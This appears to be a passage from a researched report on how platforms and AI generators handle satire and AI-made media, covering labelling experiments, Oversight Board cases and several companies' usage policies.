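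The humour flag could plausibly work better than a fact-checker's warning for two reasons. Readers who see a warning have to accept an outsider's verdict on something they may want to be true, and they can dismiss the fact-checker as biased. It is harder to argue with a publisher's own description of itself. That description also explains why the story sounded odd, whereas "disputed" leaves open the possibility that it is true.

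Neither a platform nor a generator has to work out what the maker of a clip meant in order to pass on the maker's own declaration. A generator could ask a comedian whether her clip is a joke and, if she says yes, keep the word "parody" on screen throughout. A platform could ask her when she uploads the clip and show her answer beside it. The generator's label is harder to lose when someone downloads the clip, but the platform's also works for clips made with other tools or with none. If the most useful signal comes from the maker, a service's skill at detecting satire matters less than whether it asks and how prominently it shows the answer.

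Someone who makes a deceptive clip can falsely call it satire when asked. But as long as the flag works, viewers will see a notice that makes them less likely to believe the clip. The lie helps the maker only if he wants an excuse more than he wants to be believed, or if he expects copies to circulate without the notice. Makers who say nothing are harder to deal with, because the flag that Garrett and Poulsen tested depends on publishers describing themselves as humorous.

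Some satirists will also have reasons not to declare their work satire, apart from the legal objections to compulsory labels. Nieman Lab's *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), a reprint of the Ohio State article, notes in its introduction that a label may seem to take the sting out of a joke. It also reports that people saw the source of labelled satire as less credible and were less likely to share the story. A satirist who wants to be taken seriously as a critic, or to reach many people, may consider that a real drawback. A platform that added the label without asking would put satire at a mild disadvantage even when the label was accurate.

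### Labels about AI

Large platforms have recently put more effort into labelling AI-made media. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels about process, which describe how someone made an item, from labels about harm, which warn that it could mislead. They tested both in two experiments in late 2023, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading.

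Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 56% of the people who saw no label believed the claim more than the typical person who saw "AI-generated" did. For "manipulated", the figure is about 61%. The largest reduction, 0.34 standard deviations, came in the second experiment from a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

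The labels differed more in their effect on behaviour. In both experiments, "AI-generated" on its own made no significant difference to whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced sharing and liking. The AI label might therefore have an advantage for satire, because it lowers belief somewhat without discouraging people from sharing a joke, though it also wouldn't discourage them from sharing a deception.

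A German experiment found no difference between a process label ("AI-generated") and a harm label ("Misleading"). In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, presented in 2026, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with real photographs. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had one of these labels. The labels lowered participants' belief that the event had happened by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful.

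The small print under the "Misleading" label also told participants that the post contained media made with AI. Both groups therefore learned how the image was made, so the experiment can't show what a warning about harm would do alone.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs that differed in tone, colour and icon, position and amount of detail. The experiment had 911 participants, including a control group that saw no labels. Labels made people more likely to believe that an image was AI-made. The design affected how much people trusted the label, but no design significantly changed their willingness to like, comment or share.

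Each labelled group in this experiment saw its label on all eight images, four of which were real photographs. The results therefore show that people follow labels, but not that labels help people tell real images from fake ones. A platform that wrongly labels a real recording of the mayor could presumably lead some people to dismiss it.

### Why "made with AI" does not mean "joke"

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked participants whether the event in each picture had really taken place. The right answer for a fabricated picture is no, whether its maker was joking or lying, so a participant could get every answer right without knowing which pictures were satire. An AI label helps people answer that question, but like a signed record in the file, it can't separate satire from deception, because a comedian's picture and a forger's would both get it.

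A harm label, by contrast, separates deceptive posts from harmless ones, but someone must first judge which posts are deceptive, and platforms and generators both find that difficult. The table applies four possible labels to the pothole example.

| Label | On the comedian's post | On the volunteer's repost ("He finally admits it") |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Accurate, but doesn't identify a joke | Accurate, but doesn't identify a joke |
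| "May mislead people" | Unfair to her if nearly all her viewers understand | Accurate |
| "This is satire" | Accurate | Wrong about what the volunteer is doing |
| "The maker posted this as a parody" | Accurate | Accurate, and contradicts his caption |

The last label works in both places because it describes only what the maker declared, which doesn't change when someone reposts the clip. It also resembles the flag Garrett and Poulsen found most effective. However, their flag described a publisher, and a label describing one video by an unknown amateur may be less persuasive.

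AI labels might even harm satirists if people take the labels as accusations. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true. Viewers who saw an AI label on the mayor clip would be right to doubt that he gave the speech, but some might also conclude that the comedian had tried to fool them. Wittenberg and colleagues did not measure what participants thought of the person who posted the image. They also used only misleading images, and they call for urgent research on how labels affect content that isn't misleading. Gamage and colleagues included entertainment images, but these are not necessarily satire.

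### After someone reposts the clip

All these experiments measured people's reactions to a post that researchers showed them with the label still attached. Most, though not the German one, also asked participants how likely they were to share the post, but not whether they would keep the label. Participants who answered "likely" could therefore have meant reposting it with the label or downloading it and sharing it without the label.

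Pawelczyk and colleagues come closest to measuring how people judge unlabelled copies, because half the AI images in their labelled groups had no label. People who had seen labels on other images became slightly more likely to believe unlabelled ones, perhaps because they assumed a fake would have been labelled. This effect was about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. It was clearer for real photographs than for AI images, where it was small enough to be due to chance.

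Even a small effect on belief in unlabelled images could matter if most copies lose their labels. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09, while seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in unlabelled AI images by about 0.01. If both figures are right and apply outside the experiment, labels would increase total belief in fakes whenever fewer than about one in nine views of them included a label. The true effect on unlabelled images could be zero, in which case labels would never cause this harm. But Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video received far more views than Kohls had followers, so it is realistic that fewer than one in nine views of a popular parody would include a label.

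The unlabelled images in that experiment were also different pictures from the labelled ones. Nobody saw the comedian's clip labelled "parody" and then saw it again presented as a confession. Some people who did would presumably remember the joke and might warn others in the replies. To measure this, researchers would have to let one group repost labelled clips however they liked, then show the copies to a second group. They could also test whether a word on the screen remains after reposting more often than a notice beside the video, and whether the second group believes the copies less.

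## How platforms have decided satire cases

Platforms have to work out for themselves which posts are false and which come from humour sites, whereas researchers in the labelling experiments already knew. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, probably has the most detailed public record of doing this, because users who disagree with its decisions can appeal to the Oversight Board, which publishes its reasons. The Star's *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024) notes that the Board operates independently, although Meta funds it. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

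### From upload to appeal

Meta can act on a post before anyone complains about it. Its software compares posts with banks of images and videos that its reviewers have already judged. Other software, called classifiers, estimates how likely a post is to break a rule or spread misinformation. Outside the United States, Meta refers suspected misinformation to independent fact-checkers. *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, a 2025 Oversight Board decision about a misleading protest video, lists some of the signals behind these referrals, including complaints that a post is false and comments expressing disbelief.

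Platforms, unlike generators, have readers' comments on a post. But people might write "he can't have said that" under a hoax or under a good joke. Such comments are a reason to check the post, but they are little help in telling which it is.

When a user reports a post, software decides whether a person should review it, and in several published cases the reports led to no human review. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerns a Facebook video that a user reported as hate speech. Meta's systems closed the report automatically, and a human reviewer saw the video only when the user appealed. In the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), six users reported a fake war video nine times without getting a review.

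The table lists the steps a post may go through, based on what Meta has told the Board in these and other cases. Most posts go through only one or two.

| Step | Who or what decides | What the decision draws on | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Software | Whether the image or video resembles a stored one | At upload, or months later |
| Classifier | Software | The post and people's reactions to it | Within a day in the war video case |
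| User report | Software, which may close the report | Whether the report seems to need a person | No fixed time |
| Moderator | A person | The post and the rules | Short enough that the Board has asked for more |
| Appeal | Another reviewer, or software alone | The post, the rules and anything the user adds | Within a day in one 2020 case |
| Fact-checking | An outside organisation | Its own research | A referral lapses after seven days |
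| Escalation | Meta's in-house policy teams | News reports, fact-checks and forensic opinions | Only if someone passes the post on |
| Oversight Board | A panel of Board members | Commissioned research, public comments and Meta's answers | Usually months |

The people with the most context review a post last. Meta lets fact-checking referrals lapse after a week because posts get most of their views in the first few days. The Oversight Board published its decision on the Biden video about nine months after someone posted it. The early steps, which could still affect what viewers believe, rely heavily on software that may use little more than the post itself.

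### "Two Buttons"

Members of the Oversight Board disagreed about a joke in *“Two buttons” meme*, decided in 2021, even though they had far more time to consider it than a moderator would. On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man can't choose between two red buttons. The user had covered the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other said that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it.

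Someone in Sri Lanka reported the comment as hate speech. One moderator agreed, but a second thought it broke a different rule, against cruelty to victims, and Facebook (now Meta) removed it for that reason. When the user appealed, the company upheld the removal but switched back to the hate-speech rule without telling the user. The user took the case to the Oversight Board the same day. Facebook had made three decisions against the user in about a day and changed its reason twice.

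Facebook had an exception for satire, though its public hate-speech rules didn't mention it. The exception covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions". Like Declercq's definition, it depends on purpose, so applying it means judging the maker's intent. Facebook had dropped a broader exception for humour in 2020 and told the Board that defining what people find funny was not workable at its scale.

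The company argued that the sweating figure could be condemning the two statements or embracing them. A majority of the Board disagreed and concluded that the user was mocking a government that both denies a crime and justifies it. They pointed out that people usually use this cartoon to expose a contradiction, that the flag stood for a government known to deny the genocide, and that the user had added a "thinking face" emoji, which is often sarcastic. A minority thought the user might have meant the statements sincerely.

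The majority's reading seems right, because a person who sincerely held both views would have little reason to present them as a painful choice. But almost all the evidence for it was in the comment itself or was common knowledge about Turkey and internet memes, so a generator asked for the same cartoon would have had nearly as much evidence.

The information that only the platform had mattered less to the decision. The comment appeared on a page for secular discussion of religion, under a post about a woman in a niqab, which had nothing to do with Armenia. The majority considered the page's international audience when judging the risk of harm to Armenians, but not when working out what the user meant. In its published reasons, the majority didn't use the user's earlier posts, the kind of evidence that most helped Bamman and Smith's sarcasm models. The user's own explanation, that the comment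 pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event", did not convince the minority, who complained that the user had not properly explained the joke.

The majority and minority also disagreed about who should bear the risk when a joke is unclear. Facebook's policy allowed it to remove hateful quotations if the user's intention was unclear. The majority objected that satire loses some of its effect if people have to announce it. The minority accepted that satire is often ambiguous but thought its target should be clear, and here the target might have been either the Turkish government or the Armenian people. More context might have narrowed this dispute, but it would not have settled whether it is worse for a platform to remove satire or to leave hate speech up.

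The Board recommended that Facebook give moderators enough time to assess satire and access to its local operations teams, who could explain cultural and political background. It also wanted moderators to have an incentive to escalate a meme when they were unsure whether it was satirical. Finally, it recommended that Facebook publish the satire exception and let users say in an appeal that the exception applied.

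Meta said in its statement on the ruling that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire", which is hard to reconcile with the exception it had described to the Board. Later in 2021, however, it promised to add information about the exception to its rules, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content*. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a commitment to let people state in an appeal that an exception to the hate-speech rule covers their post. This would be an easy way for Meta to get evidence of the maker's intent, but only after taking the post down.

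Nobody outside Meta knows whether its moderators now get more time. The Oversight Board said in its 2024 decision *Elon Musk Satire* that Meta had reported carrying out the recommendation on time and local knowledge but had published nothing that would let anyone verify this.

### Obvious jokes that broke another rule

That 2024 case was much easier than "Two Buttons". In July 2023 an Instagram user posted an image of an invented X conversation in which someone makes a string of hateful claims, such as that the Ku Klux Klan never harmed black people, and Elon Musk replies, "Looking into this". Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous organisations, then restored it when the Board asked about it. Meta's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) explains that putting the claims next to Musk's reply, as the original image did, suggested that the main purpose was to criticise Musk.

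In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, on the poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, which shows the two stars pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the image under a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". The Oversight Board's *Summary Decision on Satirical Harris-Walz Image Highlights Risk of Political Speech* calls it a commonplace satirical image that anyone would instantly recognise as such. Meta restored the image after the Board raised the case. The Star reports that Meta blamed human error. Meta also told the Board that it did not regard pinching someone's nipple through clothing as sexual activity.

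That explanation doesn't involve satire, so the reviewer may have known that the picture was a joke and still thought it broke a rule about sexual images. A better judge of satirical intent would have avoided this mistake only if the rules had told the reviewer to take the joke into account.

Two similar cases involved Meta's rule on dangerous organisations. The Oversight Board's *Supreme Court in White Hoods* concerns an edited picture of six US Supreme Court justices in Klan robes. The Board also describes a cartoon by a professional cartoonist from the Netherlands about the oppression of Afghan women under the Taliban. Meta removed both images and later restored them. Satirists who attack an extremist group usually have to name or draw it, so a check for forbidden names and symbols will flag them along with the group's supporters.

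The Board's Musk decision quotes the exception that Meta was supposed to apply in such cases. Satirical content could stay up if it satirized the offending parts, or if it attributed them to someone else in order to mock that person. A reviewer applying this exception needs to understand the post, but rarely needs to know who follows the account. The language models that did well at explaining articles from *The Betoota Advocate* might be able to flag such posts for a second look, but nobody seems to have published a test of that on Meta's past mistakes.

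### One judgement applied to many copies

Platforms can use matching to trace a copy to its source, but Meta also uses it to repeat decisions, which can spread a mistake. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a parody of the crest of Colombia's national police, posted on Facebook in September 2020 during protests over a police killing. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, when the post had been viewed three times, software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of material from criminal organisations.

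Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image went into a bank of this kind, so either two reviewers made the same mistake or the safeguard didn't work. After the image was added, the software removed identical copies across the platform, and 215 users appealed the removals.

The people who handled those appeals correctly restored the image in 210 cases, or 98%. The user whose case reached the Board had lost an appeal, so was presumably one of the other five. But the successful appeals did not take the cartoon out of the bank, so the software could keep removing new copies. The number of reversals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case.

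Meta had the information it needed to correct this mistake, including 210 decisions by its own reviewers that the image was harmless, but nobody applied those decisions to the bank. After the Board took up the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them.

The copies in the Colombia case probably meant much the same thing wherever people posted them. A fabricated clip is harder to deal with because its meaning can change with the caption. According to the Oversight Board's Biden decision, if a fact-checker rates only the video, Meta applies the rating to every copy of it. If the fact-checker rates the video and caption together, Meta applies the rating only to posts with nearly the same video and caption.

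Fact-check labels can cause mistakes whether they are applied to whole posts or to the clips inside them. The Biden clip looped real footage of the president putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly. Fact-checkers had rated many posts with this clip, but each rating covered the whole post, so the post that reached the Oversight Board got no label because its caption was different. Applying the label to every post with the clip would have also labeled posts that shared it to expose it.

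The Duterte decision shows that a small change to a video can keep a platform from matching it to versions already rated false. After the arrest of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, in March 2025, Facebook users spread footage of a protest in Serbia with added chants of his name. Fact-checkers rated several versions false. Meta did not apply the rating to the version the Oversight Board reviewed, partly because its soundtrack also included a patriotic song. The Board thought the song made no real difference, but it accepted that Meta's software might not be able to tell an added song from an added voice explaining that the video was fake.

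The pothole clip would have the same problem. The table shows what would happen if a reviewer or fact-checker saw the volunteer's repost first.

| What Meta matches | The comedian's original | The volunteer's repost | A copy with another false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video, for removal | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The video, for an "altered" rating | Rated altered | Rated altered | Rated altered |
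| The video and caption together, for a "false" rating | No change | Rated false | Missed |

In the first row, a correct judgement about the volunteer leads to the comedian being wrongly restricted. In the last row, the comedian is not restricted, but neither is anyone who rewrites the caption. Meta can also bank an item as harmless so that its software ignores later copies. If a reviewer did that for the comedian's post, the software would ignore the volunteer's repost too.

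The Board recommended in 2024 that Meta stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule. It proposed that Meta instead label every identical copy of the media to say that it has been significantly altered and may mislead. Meta would then not have to judge each caption, but the words "may mislead" could still be unfair to the comedian's original post.

### AI-made videos that Meta left up

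Meta has changed its rules on AI-made media since the Biden case. During that case, the company removed a video only if it was made with AI, was likely to mislead an average person, and showed people saying words they had never said. A separate page of the policy exempted parody and satire. Meta told the Board that it looked for visible signs of editing and for disclaimers in captions, and that it assumed a video was unlikely to mislead if it was clearly satirical or showed something impossible, such as a person surfing on the moon.

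These tests mostly concern what viewers will understand. In the Biden case, the looping was so obvious that most of the Board thought viewers would see that the clip was edited. The edit looked like a joke, but the caption called the president a "sick pedophile" in apparent earnest. A minority wanted Meta to remove the post because people might take the video as evidence of a serious crime.

Meta now relies more on labels. According to the Oversight Board's Israel–Iran decision, it has three for manipulated media:

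- "AI Info" goes on images automatically when Meta finds standard signs of AI in the file, but on video or audio only if the person who posts it discloses the use of AI.
- "High Risk" is for digitally altered media that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important.
- "High Risk AI" is the same, for media with reliable signs of AI.

Only Meta's in-house teams can apply the two "High Risk" labels, and the Board found that posts rarely reach them.

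For video, the ordinary label relies on the person posting to disclose that they used AI. A deceiver can therefore avoid the label that a rule-following satirist gets, although Meta says it may penalise people for not disclosing. If viewers come to expect a label on AI-made video, as some did in the German experiment on Instagram images, its absence could make the deceiver's clip a little more believable.

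The war video in that decision supposedly showed destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa in June 2025. It wasn't satire, but it is a good test of whether signals about a post reach someone who can review it. The video had more than 700,000 views, several commenters said it was AI-generated, and a classifier sent it to fact-checkers the day it was posted. No fact-checker rated it. When Meta's policy team examined it, they decided it was too late for a label to be useful. The Board then asked who was behind the page, and Meta disabled three accounts for breaking its rules on identity and spam.

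Satire may have contributed to a more recent mistake. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The councillor and another person reported it, and both appealed when Meta left it up. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, published in September 2026, found that no human had reviewed the video for either the reports or the appeals.

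Once the Board intervened, Meta examined the video but still decided that it needed neither removal nor an AI label. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l’Oversight Board ribalta la scelta*, the company's reasons included the video's low engagement, its supposedly satirical nature, and the absence of flags from the outside groups Meta calls trusted partners.

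Meta's reading has some basis. Someone who thought the councillor naive about refugees might mock her views by making her voice a grotesque version of them, and a minority of the Board also saw her views as the target. But the Board's summary mentions no caption calling the video a joke, and the only visible flaw it mentions is that the sound didn't quite match her face. The user had posted the video in an album with a photograph of named women, including her, at a protest against the far right. That suggests hostility to her, which fits either mockery or deception.

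The majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech, finding that it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. If the video had stayed up, the majority would have wanted a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred the milder "AI Info" label, and others thought the harm serious enough to justify removal as misinformation. Everyone accepted that the video was probably fake. It had 5,000 views and more than 50 comments, so Meta could have checked whether viewers thought it was real. Neither the Board's summary nor press reports mention such a check.

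The Board decided a second case at the same time, about an altered television interview with a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. According to TecnoAndroid, the video showed her doing absurd exercises and eating junk food. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally...'* reports that Meta automatically closed a report and an appeal, then removed the video as bullying after the Board got involved. The absurdity might have told viewers that the footage was fake, but it also ridiculed her, and a post that viewers understand can still break a rule against harassment.

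### Parody accounts and Community Notes

Other platforms also place much of the responsibility on the person who posts. X's current rule on manipulated media depends on whether someone shares it as authentic. In April 2025, X also began requiring parody accounts to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake" and not to use the same profile picture as the person they imitate. YouTube and TikTok ask creators to disclose realistic AI-made video, and YouTube exempts clearly unrealistic content.

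A rule for parody accounts applies to an account that pretends to be the mayor, but not to a comedy channel that posts a fake video of him. Christopher Kohls, who made the altered Harris advert, posted under a name of his own, so such a rule would not have covered him. An account's name, like a caption, is also lost when people download the video.

In the United States, Meta has dropped one of the few steps at which an outsider could formally label a post as satire. Fact-checkers can rate a post as satire, false, altered, partly false, missing context or true. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the US and replace it with Community Notes, a system like the one on X. Fact-checking continues in other countries.

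This means American satirists no longer risk a fact-checker rating a joke as false and Meta then showing it to fewer people. It also removes a way to tell viewers that a widely shared story began as satire. The same clip may now be treated differently in different countries. In the Duterte case, Meta temporarily ranked the original video lower in feeds, but only for users outside the US.

Community Notes on X is the older and better-studied system. Contributors can classify a post as a joke that people might mistake for fact, or as clearly satirical. Both categories concern viewers' understanding, so contributors have to predict what strangers will believe. X's software then looks for agreement between raters who have tended to disagree in the past. That makes it hard for one political camp to get a note published on its own, but whether people find a joke obvious may depend on whether they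 like its target.

There is little direct evidence on how Community Notes handles satire. Notes were missing or late on the Harris advert and on false claims about the Israel–Hamas war, but these cases involved bitter political disputes, and the system may work better on ordinary jokes than they suggest. However, fabricated videos of politicians tend to be part of such disputes.

### Why these cases give no error rate

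In the six satire cases described here, from "Two Buttons" to the Taliban cartoon, Meta removed the post and then either reversed its decision or lost before the Board. In all five cases about altered or AI-made video, it left the video up at first. Meta may be too strict with jokes and too lenient with fakes, but these cases can't establish that.

The published cases reached the public because somebody disputed them. A satirist whose post stays up has nothing to appeal, and many people whose posts Meta removes won't bother to. The Musk, Harris–Walz, Supreme Court and Taliban cases are even less representative, because the Oversight Board publishes summary decisions of this kind only when Meta has already admitted a mistake. Every one of them will therefore contain an error, however good Meta's moderators are.

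Suppose a platform handles 100,000 satirical posts a year and wrongly removes 1,000 of them. If a board publishes six of those mistakes, readers can't tell from the public record whether the platform wrongly removed 1,000 posts or 30,000.

The 98% success rate for appeals over the Colombian cartoon is no better as a general measure, because it covers one mistake that software repeated many times and leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. Meta calculated the total number of removals, which would at least have shown how far the mistake spread, but barred the Board from publishing it. Meta said the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

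No large platform appears to publish an error rate for satire. In 2022 the Board asked Meta to publish the rate at which reviewers wrongly add harmless content to its banks, broken down by rule. That would not isolate satire, because the six satirical posts were judged to break rules on hate speech, dangerous organisations and bullying. Meta would need a random sample of posts, including ones nobody had reported, and a separate judgement about which were satirical. It could ask the people who made the posts whether they meant them as satire, and show the posts to a sample of viewers to see how many were fooled. The two methods would sometimes give different answers, so Meta would have to publish a rate for each.

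## How AI generators handle requests for satire

An AI generator can ask the author what they mean before it produces anything, whereas Meta's reviewers usually see a post after publication and have to work out what its author meant.

### What a generator can see and do

When a comedian asks an AI video service for a clip of a mayor registering potholes as wetlands, the service has her prompt, the rest of the conversation, any photographs she uploads and whatever records it keeps of her account. She may mention that the clip is for a comedy channel. If she doesn't, the service can ask what it is for and who will see it, or offer a version with "parody" on the screen throughout. The service usually can't check whether a stated purpose is true.

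OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the checks on a request for a still image:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's rules.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, examines the text and any uploaded pictures, because a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
3. The monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it.

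OpenAI says it trained the monitor to reason about the intent behind a prompt, so the company evidently thinks a generator can learn something about intent. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built image generation into its chat model so that images could draw on all of the model's knowledge. That would include who a president is and what he is unlikely to say, though perhaps not much about one city's mayor.

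Companies also look for patterns across requests. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says that automated systems and human reviewers look for behaviour that suggests misuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user it suspects of breaking its rules.

When a generator receives a request, it does not have access to the eventual caption, the audience or the people who will share the item. In 2023 Midjourney, an image generator, banned a user named Brown who had made fake photographs of politicians cheating on their spouses. He said in an interview quoted by Futurism that he had never presented them as real, but he knew that other people had shared some of them out of context. Midjourney could not have learned from his prompts who would copy the pictures. Its *Community Guidelines* ask users to consider how other people might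 view images they share elsewhere, which leaves users to predict how viewers will understand them.

A generator can also mark an item before it spreads. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to its images and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) reports that many videos from OpenAI's Sora tool had a moving watermark with the creator's name. The name can help viewers look into the maker's intent, which a bare "AI-generated" label does not. For a written joke such as a fake press release, a generator can put "satire" in the headline, though anyone can delete the word.

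### Rules about deception

Of the large developers compared here, only Anthropic names satire as an exception in its main rules. Its *Usage Policy* bans impersonating real people to mislead an audience about where content came from, but adds that this "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The rule combines a test of intent to mislead with a test of disclosure, which a reviewer can look for in the item itself.

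Disclosure is easier to judge, but the generator can check only the part that appears in its own output. If Claude writes a fake speech for the mayor with "parody" in the title, the disclosure is in the text. Claude can't check a disclosure that the comedian says she will put in her caption, so it has to trust her. A separate rule on elections bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". That rule has no exception for satire, though a clearly labelled parody arguably doesn't appear to come from the candidate.

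Anthropic used to avoid some of these questions by banning all campaign and lobbying content. Its August 2025 *Usage Policy Update* says users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic replaced the ban with rules against deceptive or disruptive uses. Less legitimate content is probably restricted as a result, but Claude now has to make judgements that were unnecessary under the ban.

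Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) takes a similar approach with less detail about jokes. According to Search Engine Journal, its rules on deception cover undisclosed impersonation and misrepresenting where content came from. 9to5Google reports that Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but that the company gives no further detail. Satire could easily count as artistic, but Google decides when to make an exception, so a satirist can't be sure of one in advance.

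SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, sets the rules for Grok. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "deceptively impersonating a real person", which a sincere parodist doesn't do. It also bans portraying someone "in a false light", with no exception for satire. Read literally, the second rule covers a great deal of parody, such as an invented remark about wetlands that makes a mayor look foolish. SpaceXSI may not apply the rule that way, but the policy gives users little help in working out whether a joke is allowed.

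SpaceXSI also forbids users from removing watermarks or records of origin from its output. Proof that a user deliberately removed one would be some evidence of intent to deceive. But the rule binds only people who use the service. The volunteer in the pothole example downloaded the comedian's clip from her channel and may never have agreed to the generator's terms.

### Likeness, consent and flat bans

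OpenAI relies more on consent. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They cover photorealistic images and voices but don't mention satire. Because the test is whether the output "could confuse" viewers, the generator has to predict their reaction before anyone sees it. A cartoon of a mayor should pass, but a realistic video in his own voice might not, even if the comedian who requested it doesn't mean to deceive anyone, because someone could still be confused. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly.

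OpenAI has explained why it doesn't want to judge more than this. When it began allowing images of public figures in March 2025, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person shown can blur. OpenAI also didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to count as a public figure. It created a list that people could join to opt out of being depicted by its tools.

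An opt-out list is simple to apply, and it stops deceivers even if they lie about their purpose. But it lets the target decide, who has the strongest motive to stop the joke. A president with a large staff is also more likely to know about the list than a town councillor.

In October 2025, OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained that they were disrespectful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes the company as acknowledging "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, while holding that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likeness. Few viewers can have thought the videos were real, so a rule against deception would not have given the estate what it wanted.

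Consent rules also rely on trusting the user. Digital Watch reports that Sora users could upload pictures of other people only after stating that those people had agreed. But a false claim of consent is easier to expose than a false claim of satirical purpose, because the person pictured can say that they never agreed.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also bars all users, not just official campaigns, from producing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate. The ban applies whatever the messages' tone, even when the support or opposition is only implied. One parody probably falls outside a rule about scale, but a satirist who produced dozens of mocking adverts before an election might break it without deceiving anyone.

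Midjourney's rules are broader. Its guidelines ban "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", images for political campaigns and images meant to influence an election. The election rule depends on whether the creator intends to influence voters, even if they don't intend to deceive them. A satirist who thinks the mayor is incompetent may well hope that people will vote him out, so the rule could cover their work.

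By 2023, Midjourney was also blocking images of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the only world leader whose images it blocked at the time, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). Its founder, David Holz, said that the company wanted to "minimize drama" and that political satire could endanger its users in China. Because satire was the reason for the ban, a generator that was better at recognizing satirical intent would have refused more requests.

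In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake Joe Biden voice that a political operative had made with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reports that the company banned the account responsible and then added a list of "no-go" voices covering candidates for US president and UK prime minister. It already prohibited cloning private people's voices without their consent. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) applies to what users submit, what they create and how they use the result, including through other companies' products built on its technology.

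The table applies these rules to the comedian's request. The last column is an interpretation because none of the companies has ruled on such a clip.

| Company | Main test for a fake of a politician | What it would probably mean for the comedian |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether it misleads people about its origin | Claude could write the script if she labels it as parody |
| Google | Whether it misleads, with possible exceptions for art | Probably allowed if she discloses that it is fake |
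| SpaceXSI | Whether it deceives or shows someone in a false light | Unclear, because the clip isn't deceptive but does misrepresent him |
| OpenAI | Whether a likeness used without consent could confuse people | A cartoon is probably fine, a realistic video doubtful |
| Midjourney | Whether it is inflammatory or meant to influence an election | A mild image might pass, but not one meant to cost him votes |
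| ElevenLabs, 2024 list | Whether the voice belongs to a listed candidate | A list of national candidates would not cover a mayor |

The Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI rules require a judgement about deception, so mistakes can block satire or allow deceptive content. ElevenLabs only checks for a match with a name on its list, so it will block all satire in a listed candidate's voice but won't stop deception that uses other voices.

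### Recent tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

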